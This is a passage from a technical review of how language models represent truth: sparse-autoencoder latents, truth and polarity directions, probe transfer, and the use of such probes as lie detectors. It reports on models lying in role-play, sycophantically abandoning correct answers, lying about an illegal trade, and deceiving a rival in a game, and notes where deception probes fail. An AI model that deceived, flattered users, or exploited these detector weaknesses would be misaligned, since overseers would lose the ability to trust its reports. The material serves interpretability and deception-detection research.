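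Interventions were less successful than in the Gemma models. Changing the single latent had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. Switching off 200 latents had a much larger effect than switching off random ones, but it made the answers worse. For known entities, the share of wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and that of correct answers fell from 8% to zero. Researchers therefore can't tell whether an intervention had the intended effect by comparing it with random latents, only by checking the answers.

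### Missing, split or never sparse

Entity recognition is close to a sparse feature, but none of these experiments found a similar latent for the truth of statements. One explanation is that truth is not sparse in any dictionary. A model may have no shared feature for "this claim is correct", only many small differences between the activations for true and false statements, which a dense probe adds up. If so, improving SAEs would not produce a truth latent.

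The other explanation is that the feature exists but current dictionaries miss it or split it. The training loss gives a reason to expect splitting. Suppose statements come from ten topics, and the SAE has one latent for each topic, one for "true" and one for "false". Every statement activates two latents and incurs a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with 20 combined latents, such as "true statement about a city", needs only one active latent per statement, which reduces the penalty to λ. If the dictionary has room for the extra entries, the combined latents give a lower loss.

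Splitting would make single latents look much weaker than the underlying signal. In this example, the latent for true statements about cities is active on 10% of all true statements and on no false ones. Those 10% score higher than every false statement and the other 90% tie with the false ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Five such latents together reach 0.75, and all ten reach 1. A dense probe could reach 1 with a single direction if the ten latents have a common component.

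Several SAE studies have found latents tied to narrow kinds of error. In *HalluSAE* (2026), each hallucination latent is linked to a particular kind of mistake, such as giving the year as 1993 whatever the right answer, or confusing pairs such as Tesla and Edison. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent in Llama3.1-8B that is active before invented numbers and times. Suppressing it did not stop the model from inventing numbers, which suggests that other latents contribute to the same error.

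Wording, like topic, can divide a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly but scored only 0.64 after they translated the texts into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, a small study of logical coherence, Lee (2026) found a latent in Gemma 3 4B that was active only on paradoxes, but on just 9% of them (about three of 32). A dense probe at the same layer separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.69.

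A dictionary can also get the features wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training text, reconstruction alone cannot separate them. A truth feature that nearly always accompanied fluent, plausible text could end up inside a latent for plausibility. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE set to use the wrong number of latents per token learns incorrect features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* warns that training the same SAE twice on the same data may yield different concepts.

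SAE reconstructions may also lose some information. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced a model's activations with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's predictions got worse. For Llama-3-8B, the reconstructions preserved predictions better in later layers than in early and middle ones. This is inconvenient for work on truth, because truth probes often do best in the middle layers.

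But lost information is unlikely to be the main problem everywhere. In the deception tests, the upper-bound probe did about as well on the full set of latents as on dense activations, so the SAE had kept the signal, though it is unclear how many latents share it. Dictionary size doesn't seem to be the cause either. Kantamneni and colleagues found that increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 latents to a million made almost no difference to probe performance, and that eight SAE designs did not differ significantly. However, a larger dictionary could recover missing features while splitting others further, so this result is stronger evidence against missing features than against splitting.

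On most of the 113 datasets, accuracy rose fairly smoothly as the probe received more latents. Both remaining explanations predict such a curve for truth, but they differ in what should happen on a new topic. Suppose each topic's truth latent has the direction 0.6t + 0.8uᵢ, where t is a common truth direction and the uᵢ are perpendicular to t and to one another. Each latent has a cosine of 0.6 with t, but the average of ten has a cosine of 0.92. If truth is split in this way, averaging the directions of latents found on cities, medicines and other topics should give a dense probe that works on statements about a topic outside that set. If the latents have nothing in common except the label, the averaged probe should do no better than chance on that topic.

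Ferrando and colleagues' selection rule could also be used to test directly whether a single general truth latent exists. A researcher could score how well each latent separates true from false statements at the token that completes the claim, then rank the latents by their lowest score across topics and across plain and negated sentences. If the top latent separated statements on new topics nearly as well as a dense probe, that would be strong evidence for a sparse truth feature. If it scored low, truth might still be split among several latents, so the test with averaged directions is also needed.

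## How many directions separate true from false statements

A dense probe separates true from false statements along a single direction, whether or not any dictionary contains a truth latent. Statements containing "not" complicate the simplest explanation, which is that the model has one truth direction shared by all factual statements.

Azaria and Mitchell trained an early truth classifier on affirmative statements only. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that the classifier failed on negated statements, and concluded that it had learned something that merely correlated with truth in its training data. Marks and Tegmark found that training on both kinds of statement fixes the failure. That left open whether the language model has one general truth direction or a separate one for each kind.

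A direction that separates true from false affirmative statements can do much worse than chance on negated ones. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It separated new affirmative statements with an AUROC of 0.981, but its AUROC on negated statements was 0.079, which means that false statements usually scored higher than true ones.

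### A general direction and one that flips

Bürger and colleagues explain this with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation vector at the statement's last token as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average vector for statements of the same topic and polarity (affirmative or negated). The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both polarities. Along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, true affirmative statements score higher than false ones, but true negated statements score lower than false ones. Subtracting the false vector from the true one gives 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones.

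Suppose that μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). A probe trained only on the affirmative statements then finds the direction (1, 2):

| Statement | τ | p | Activation vector | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Riga is in Peru | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Riga is not in Peru | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
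| Riga is not in Latvia | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative direction gets both negated statements wrong, while t_G gets all four right. How badly the affirmative direction does depends on the lengths of the two vectors, because

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_G and t_P are equally long, the affirmative and negated directions are perpendicular and the probe performs at chance on negated statements. This fits the roughly perpendicular axes that Marks and Tegmark plotted for LLaMA-2-13B. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 between the affirmative and negated directions, which would make t_P about 1.6 times as long as t_G if t_G and t_P are perpendicular.

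So a single direction is enough to classify these statements, even though describing them takes two. A difference-of-means probe finds that direction only if its training set balances affirmative and negated statements. If 80% of the training statements in the example are affirmative, the difference of means points along (1, 1.2) and still gets both negated statements wrong. Logistic regression is less sensitive to the balance here, because the widest-margin separator is (1, 0) whatever the proportions.

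Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors by least squares in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, using six topics with affirmative and negated versions of every statement. t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. Along t_P, the AUROC on topics left out of the fit was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar plane in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA2 models.

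### Is there a third direction?

To look for further directions, Bürger and colleagues subtracted each dataset's mean and averaged the true and the false statements separately. They then computed the principal components of these averages, the perpendicular directions along which the averages vary most. With affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the variance. When they added negated statements, the first two components explained more than 60% and closely matched t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no prominent third component.

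The remaining variance is not negligible, though. With six topics, the first component would explain 60% of the variance if the truth vectors of any two topics had a cosine of about 0.5. Averaging also removes any variation in how truth is represented within a topic. Bürger and colleagues therefore claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

Not every statement uses both. Comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separated along t_G but not along t_P.

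### The TTPD probe

TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction) is a classifier based on this analysis. It estimates t_G by least squares, then fits a direction p that separates affirmative from negated statements, whether or not they are true. It projects each activation vector onto t_G and p and fits a logistic regression to the two projections. Despite their similar names, p and t_P are different directions.

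The polarity axis helps because negation can shift all scores along t_G. Suppose true affirmative statements score 1 and false ones score −1, and negation lowers every score by 2. True negated statements then score −1 and false ones score −3, so no single threshold separates true from false for both kinds. With the polarity score as a second input, the classifier can use a different threshold for each kind.

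TTPD and ordinary logistic regression were about equally accurate on topics left out of training (93.9% and 94.6%). TTPD did better on 104 replies, some honest and some lies, in which LLaMA3 played characters such as a salesperson with a faulty product. It classified 93.8% of these replies correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But a difference-of-means probe trained on the same balanced data reached 90.5% without a polarity axis, so most of TTPD's advantage seems to come from how it estimates the truth direction.

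### Effective rank, and the effect of a third class

sAwMIL fits separate directions for true and for false statements, which allows a more direct test of whether they are opposites. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of dimensions they span. For two vectors it is 2 unless they lie exactly on one line, which never happens with real data. Effective rank is a graded version. Put the vectors in the columns of a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which measure how far the set extends along perpendicular directions. The usual definition is then

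p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j,  effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

Two vectors of length one with cosine c have the singular values √(1 + c) and √(1 − c), which gives:

| Cosine between the directions | −1 | −0.9 | −0.82 | −0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 1 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2 |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report an average effective rank of 1.93 for sAwMIL's is-true and is-false directions, and 1.73 for those of ordinary support vector machines trained on last tokens. Under the definition above, these ranks correspond to cosines of about −0.5 and −0.82. All the cosines were above −1, and sAwMIL's were less negative. Because sAwMIL also transferred better, they conclude that models encode true and false as related concepts rather than as opposite poles.

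This conclusion doesn't follow, because the training task can produce such cosines by itself. Each probe has to separate one class from the other two. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0), and statements about invented things at (0, 1.73), so the three classes are equally far apart. Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites on the horizontal axis. But the is-true probe must also exclude statements about invented things, so its direction tilts away from them, to (0.87, −0.5). The is-false direction tilts the same way, to (−0.87, −0.5). Their cosine is −0.5 and their effective rank is 1.93, exactly sAwMIL's average. Any three equally distant classes, such as statements about cities, medicines and words, would give the same numbers.

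sAwMIL's rank is higher than that of the ordinary machines even though they use the same three classes, so a third class alone can't explain the difference. But sAwMIL also trains on sentence fragments such as "The city of Riga is in", which are negative examples for every probe. This could push both directions towards whatever marks a completed claim. If the directions are (1, s) and (−1, s), where s is their shared component, a modest increase in s from 0.31 to 0.58 would change their cosine from −0.82 to −0.5, enough to account for the whole difference.

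A better test would be to train only on true and false statements about real things, and check whether a second direction improves classification of new statements. The existing result is better evidence about the third class, whose invented names seem to move activations off the line between true and false. This is plausible because Ferrando and colleagues found latents for unknown entities.

### Pairs that differ in one word

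Vicidomini's main experiments, which avoid both negation and a third class, use pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Subtracting the activation vectors at the two full stops gives one difference per pair. A singular value decomposition then finds v₁, the direction with the largest sum of squared projections of these differences. Swapping the true and false members of a pair only reverses the sign of its difference, which doesn't affect the squares. The method can therefore find v₁ without labels and needs them only to decide which end means "true".

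In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this axis had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts, compared with 0.989 for a logistic probe with an L2 penalty. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, which includes many obscure facts, the axis scored 0.792 and the probe 0.854. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the axis scored 0.638 and the probe 0.841. Vicidomini concludes that the truth of well-known facts lies mostly along one direction, while the signal for unknown facts is spread over more directions.

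To test this, Vicidomini measured how many of 200 CounterFact facts each of 14 models could complete correctly, and compared this share with the gap between the axis and the probe. Nine of the models are:

| Model | Facts completed | AUROC of single axis | AUROC of probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
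| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |
| Granite-1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite-3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |

The paper states that the gap shrinks within each family as models complete more facts. The Llama models fit this rule, but the gap grows slightly from the smallest Qwen model to the next and from the smaller Granite model to the larger. These increases are within sampling error, so they neither refute nor support the rule. The Gemma models conflict with it more clearly. Instruction tuning nearly eliminated their gap while the share of facts they completed hardly changed, so something other than knowledge must affect the gap.

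The gap is also a doubtful measure of dimensionality, because a logistic probe uses only one direction too. The two directions being compared are the one along which the pairs differ most and the one that best separates the classes. They can differ greatly even if the model stores truth along a single direction, as in the earlier example where logistic regression tilted its weights to cancel the effect of a city's fame. A more direct test would be to give a classifier additional singular directions. When Vicidomini used the first two together in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC went from 0.938 to 0.931 on common facts and from 0.792 to 0.795 on CounterFact. The second direction therefore did not help on affirmative statements, and whatever the full probe gains must come from other directions.

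The choice of token also affects the result. Removing the final full stop makes the last token the word that differs between the sentences, and this reduced the average gap over six models from 0.094 to 0.016. Vicidomini argues that the axis then partly reflects which word that is rather than a judgement about the sentence.

When affirmative and negated pairs were mixed, the leading axis had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The four-point example shows why. The differences between true and false are (2, 4) for affirmative statements and (2, −4) for negated ones, so their squares sum to 8 along t_G and 32 along t_P. The leading axis is therefore t_P, which accounts for most of the difference between true and false statements but can't tell them apart, because both score 2 and −2 along it.

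### Removing a direction and fitting again

Another way to count directions is to fit a probe, remove its direction w from every activation vector, and fit a new probe on what remains:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

The procedure, iterative nullspace projection, repeats these steps until accuracy falls to chance. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, applied it to deception in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They had the models write arguments for right or wrong answers to exam questions, then used probes on the last token to tell the two apart. They report about 20 directions for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 each for Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B, a reasoning model.

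These numbers are far above two, but they don't show that the models have 100 concepts of deception, because probes can keep working for several rounds even when there is only one truth direction. In the fame example, true statements sit at (3, 2) and (−1, −2) and false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1). After that direction is removed, only (1, 1) remains, where the true statements score 5 and −3 and the false ones 3 and −5. A second probe therefore reaches an AUROC of 0.75, although truth changes only the first coordinate. Removing the difference of means, (2, 0), would instead have left the true and false statements with identical scores.

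Estimation error has a similar effect. If each fitted direction has a cosine of 0.5 with what is left of the truth direction, each round removes a quarter of its remaining squared length. After ten rounds, 24% of the original length remains.

Many of the directions could also be redundant. An argument for a wrong answer may differ from an honest one in vocabulary, tone and confidence, and a probe could use any of these to predict the same label. The procedure makes the weight vectors perpendicular, but the scores along them can still rise and fall together. Showing that two directions represent different things requires texts on which their predictions differ. Negated statements provide this test for t_G and t_P, but the deception experiment has no comparable test for its 20 to 100 directions.

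In a more informative version of the experiment, Bürger and colleagues removed the plane spanned by t_G and t_P and could still fit a direction that separated true from false statements about cities. This direction failed on other topics, which suggests that it relied on features specific to cities. When they added statements joined by "and" to the training data, the new direction also worked on joined statements about other topics, so some general structure exists outside the plane. That structure added little to the accuracy of a direction trained on plain and negated statements.

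Extra directions have not made lie detectors more reliable either. Moustafa and colleagues also ran their lie-detection tests on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths. Average AUROC was 0.47 for logistic regression, 0.48 for a probe restricted to a truth and polarity plane, and 0.47 for a probe based on repeated projection.

### A one-layer model that learns a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues use a transformer small enough to analyse by hand to give a possible explanation for why training produces so few general directions when a model stores thousands of separate facts. Each training text consists of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "Riga Latvia Lima Peru". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

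A model that can tell whether the first attribute is correct can predict the second one better. With many possible attributes, this lowers the average prediction error by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The gain is one bit at ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

In the simplest version, every token has one coordinate for its presence in the input and another for predicting it as the next token. Attention applies a matrix W to the average of the tokens so far. After training, W has a regular structure. For "Riga", it subtracts from Riga's input coordinate and adds to the coordinate that predicts Latvia. For "Latvia", it does the reverse to the same two coordinates. If all four changes are the same size, they cancel completely in "Riga Latvia".

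In "Riga Peru" they don't cancel, because "Riga" has the same effect as before but "Peru" adds to Lima's input coordinate and subtracts from the prediction of Peru. Four non-zero coordinates remain, so false statements give longer activation vectors than true ones. A linear probe can't yet use this difference in length, because the leftover coordinates differ for every false pair. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear separator exists at this point.

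Normalisation then makes the difference linear by dividing each vector by its length. The vector at the attribute also contains a 1 for the token itself and a 1 for its position in the text. Suppose the four leftover coordinates have size 1 as well:

| Text | Non-zero coordinates | Length | Position coordinate after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga Latvia | 2 | √2 = 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Riga Peru | 6 | √6 = 2.45 | 0.41 |

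A threshold between 0.41 and 0.71 on the position coordinate now separates true from false for every subject. The facts occupy many coordinates, but each comparison affects the shared coordinate only through the length of the vector, so one direction is enough to separate true from false however many facts the model has memorised. Dividing by that length also makes the model more confident about the second attribute after a true statement, which lowers its prediction error.

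When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters of a one-layer model with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. Linear separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and again it was present only in the normalised representations. Small transformers with feed-forward layers, trained on sentences from CounterFact, also memorised the facts first and developed linear separation later.

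Evidence from full-sized models is less specific. Llama-3-8B was 4.55 times less likely to answer a CounterFact prompt correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements to the activations in layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely again. These results show that the model reacts to earlier falsehoods, but not that it detects them by cancellation.

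The theory also assumes that false statements cluster in ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues support this with annotated news articles, in which two events from the same article were both "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label applies to events that the text presents as not having happened. An accurate report that a meeting did not take place would get the label, so the figures measure the clustering of negated events more than of false claims.

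The one-layer model's training texts contain no negation, so it can't be used to study how t_G and t_P differ. Its mechanism suggests what t_P might be, though. The cancellation tests whether a subject and an attribute belong together, and "Riga" and "Latvia" belong together even in the false statement "Riga is not in Latvia". A signal for such matches would therefore point towards true for affirmative statements and towards false for negated ones, as t_P does. To obtain t_G, the model would have to combine the match with the word "not". This would also explain why number comparisons don't separate along t_P, since models are unlikely to have memorised "fifty-one" and "sixty-seven" as a pair. Adding a token for "not" to the training texts would test the idea. If it is right, the match direction should appear before the general truth direction.

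## Whether different kinds of truth share a direction

The number of dimensions a model uses to represent truth depends on how much different kinds of truth share directions. If a model stored the truth of statements about cities along one direction, the truth of statements about medicines along another, and so on for a hundred subjects, a probe for any one subject would need a single direction, but the truth signal as a whole would occupy a hundred dimensions.

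Marks and Tegmark, and later Bürger and colleagues, found directions that worked on topics outside the training data, which suggests one general truth direction. Azizian and colleagues found that directions did not transfer between tasks, and concluded that each task has its own truth direction.

Successful transfer supports a general direction only if shared wording doesn't explain it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by comparing Marks and Tegmark's probes for two LLaMA-2 models with classifiers trained on the wording alone. After training on plain and negated city statements, the word classifier had an accuracy of 0.50 on negated translation statements, which is chance, while the probes had accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99. A word classifier trained on "larger than" number comparisons got every "smaller than" comparison wrong, presumably because the same numbers in the same order now have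 the opposite truth value. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe did hardly better, with an accuracy of 0.07, and the 70-billion-parameter model's probe reached 0.55.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that both positions are partly right. On their view, a model has some directions that work for every kind of truth, some that work for only one kind, and others in between. They tested five kinds:

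| Kind | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Water has the formula H₂O | Water has the formula CO₂ |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | "This is not wrong", about a harmless action | "This is wrong", about the same action |

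They put each claim into the assistant's reply, averaged the activation vectors over the reply's tokens in layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and fitted a logistic probe for each kind of claim. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new claims of its own kind, and the probes also worked well on the other kinds. For example, the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical claims.

Two choices favour this result. The researchers picked the layer, the type of probe and the averaging because this combination transferred best among their own datasets. In every set except the ethical one, a language model wrote the false claims by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not", so a probe that responded only to negation would gain some accuracy on four of the five sets. Testing a classifier trained only on the words would show how much of the transfer this explains.

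Ying and colleagues then added two kinds of lie. For the sycophantic set, the model first answered science and mathematics questions on its own, then saw each question again from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model dropped its first answer to agree with the expert. In the honest counterpart, the expert preferred the model's first answer and the model kept it, so agreement with the expert can't distinguish lies from honest replies.

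In the expectation-inverted set, true and false statements follow the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user expects false statements, so the researchers label the true ones as lies.

Probes for the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these two sets. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional claims, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five kinds.

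Reversed labels explain much of the poor performance on the expectation-inverted set. With these labels, a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0. A score of 0.55 means that the probes don't consistently follow either literal truth or the user's expectations. The score of 0.28 is less of a failure than it looks, since reversing the probe's sign gives 0.72.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the same ambiguity in a game where a model should tell a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those trials could be detecting either. In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted to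 both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the true bit on the same activations. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may be detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt, which states it. Still, its score shows that the activations contained the true bit despite the first probe's low score.

Reversed labels can't explain the failure on sycophancy, because Ying and colleagues got nearly the same result when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, where every lie is also a factual error. The format may matter more, since the truth of a reply such as "I believe the best answer is (D)" depends on a technical question and on what option D contains. Testing the factual probes on right and wrong replies to the same questions, without the expert, would separate the effect of the format from that of sycophancy.

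### Perpendicular probes with the same scores

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their weight vectors using Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

Here u and v are the weight vectors of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors in the test data. If the activations varied equally in all directions, the formula would give the ordinary cosine between u and v. Otherwise, it weights each direction by the activations' variance along it. The result is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because the numerator is the covariance of those scores.

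A two-dimensional example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Let truth set the first coordinate to 1 or −1, while the second varies only between 0.01 and −0.01. Probe A has the weights (1, 1) and probe B has (1, −1):

| Statement | Activation vector | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0.01) | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| True | (1, −0.01) | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| False | (−1, 0.01) | −0.99 | −1.01 |
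| False | (−1, −0.01) | −1.01 | −0.99 |

The probes are perpendicular, with an ordinary cosine of 0, yet they give every statement nearly the same score because they differ only along the second coordinate, which barely varies. The first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.0001, so the Mahalanobis similarity is (1 − 0.0001)/(1 + 0.0001) = 0.9998.

The result depends on the data as well as the probes. If the second coordinate varied between 1 and −1, the first probe would score the four statements 2, 0, 0, −2 and the second would score them 0, 2, −2, 0, so the correlation between their scores would be 0. Two probes can therefore be nearly equivalent in one domain and very different in another, which is one reason transfer from A to B can succeed when transfer from B to A fails.

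Real activations resemble the first case. The model's activations in these experiments have 8,192 coordinates, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data vary substantially along fewer than 100 directions. Thousands of other directions barely affect the scores, so training only weakly constrains the weights along them. Those weights can still dominate the ordinary cosine.

Across pairs of datasets, Mahalanobis similarity to a probe trained on the test domain predicted AUROC almost perfectly, with R² = 0.98 (R² is the share of variation that a straight line explains). The ordinary cosine reached 0.56. To see why, suppose the probe trained on the test domain is so good that its score is practically 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Another probe separates the class means by s noise standard deviations, so its scores are s/2 or −s/2 plus noise with variance 1. With equally many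 true and false statements, its correlation with the first probe is

(s/2) / √(1 + s²/4) = s / √(4 + s²)

If the noise follows a bell curve, its AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. This gives:

| Separation s | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis similarity | 0 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

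AUROC and similarity level off at similar rates as s grows, so AUROC rises by roughly 0.06 for every 0.1 of similarity. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) prove the relation in general form in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. They confirm it on three models and 24 datasets, some about gender or general text classification, with R² above 0.93 in every condition. The R² for ordinary cosine similarity falls as low as 0.06. With difference-of-means probes, the fit of the Mahalanobis measure drops to 0.79.

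The near-perfect prediction thus follows mostly from the mathematics of good linear probes and is little evidence about how models represent truth in particular. It also requires labelled data from the test domain, so researchers can't use it to forecast whether a probe will catch a new kind of lie.

Nearly perpendicular probe weights are weak evidence that the signals are separate. In the data of Ying and colleagues, the ordinary cosine is close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer. The failed transfer that Azizian and colleagues observed is separate evidence, because a better measure of similarity doesn't raise the probes' AUROCs. Where transfer fails, the probes do score the answers differently, though this too is compatible with a shared truth direction.

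### Looking for general and specific directions

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe, even on the two kinds of lie. They take this as proof that general truth directions exist and that training on a single domain fails to find them.

But they trained this joint probe on examples from every domain on which they tested it. With 8,192 weights, it could have combined several separate directions, like Azizian and colleagues' joint probe. It also has to accept a true statement in the ordinary sets and reject it in the expectation-inverted one, so it can't be detecting literal truth alone. It must combine truth with the instruction, much as the polarity direction combines truth with negation.

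The researchers used iterative nullspace projection in stages to isolate directions that differ in how many domains they cover. They fitted a probe to all domains, removed its direction, and repeated this to get five general directions. The first of these had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical claims and 1.00 on insider trading, a test in which a model may lie about an illegal trade. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and fitted new probes to single domains. Most of the resulting directions performed well in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere.

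These leftover directions are real features of the datasets, but they don't necessarily represent truth. If the altered claims about fiction differ from the originals in some incidental way, a probe can still use that difference to tell them apart after the general directions are removed.

A second experiment used LEACE, a method that changes activation vectors as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from predicting a given label. After erasing one kind of truth, the researchers fitted new probes to the other kinds. The new probes were still almost perfect in their own domains. They also transferred well to some other domains, but failed on others.

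LEACE makes the average true and false vectors equal for the kind of truth it erases. If another kind had exactly the same difference between its averages, erasing the first would have erased the second too, so the kinds must differ, but perhaps only slightly. If two truth vectors have a cosine of 0.95, removing one leaves 31% of the other's length. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte report that the best direction separates the classes by more than 20 standard deviations on every task. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, about six standard deviations would remain after such a removal, still enough for an AUROC of almost 1. The uneven transfer after erasure is better evidence that the domains share some directions and not others.

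### Steering, and the effect of chat training

The general directions were worse for steering than domain-specific ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues added directions to layer 15's feed-forward output while the model processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07 because it made both answers more likely but increased the wrong answer's log-probability more.

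These effects are small, since a change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by only 1.05. The test also favours directions from factual datasets, because all its questions are factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, so the effect seems to depend on whether a direction suits the task, not on how specific it is.

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, appears to make the model represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood. Probes for the non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama's 70- and 8-billion-parameter models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. If the multiple-choice format is the same in both versions, it can't account for this drop. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic,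 but they haven't tested whether it causes the behaviour. In Qwen models, the change appeared only when the probes had a stronger L2 penalty.

### Layers, instructions and harder tasks

Whether a truth direction looks general can depend on the layer alone. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes fitted on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was near 0. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both.

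The balance between Bürger and colleagues' two directions changes at the same time. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer they analysed, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Their two-dimensional plane may therefore describe an intermediate stage of processing.

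Choosing a better layer doesn't always help a probe transfer between kinds of deception. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, retrained probes for one kind of instructed deception at the layer that worked best for another, and transfer did not improve on average.

Instructions also affect the direction. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" before the statement and ended with "Answer:", the probes for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those for bare statements. Different questions about truth led to similar directions. When the prompt kept the question but left out the word "Answer", the directions were again close to those for bare statements. An unrelated sentence followed by the statement and "Answer:" also shifted them, though less. Part of the effect may therefore come from what the model has to predict at the last token, which is a verdict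 after "Answer:" but a continuation of the text after a full stop.

These instructions improved transfer in some cases. For example, a probe trained on arithmetic with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", worked poorly on simple facts without the instructions but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with them.

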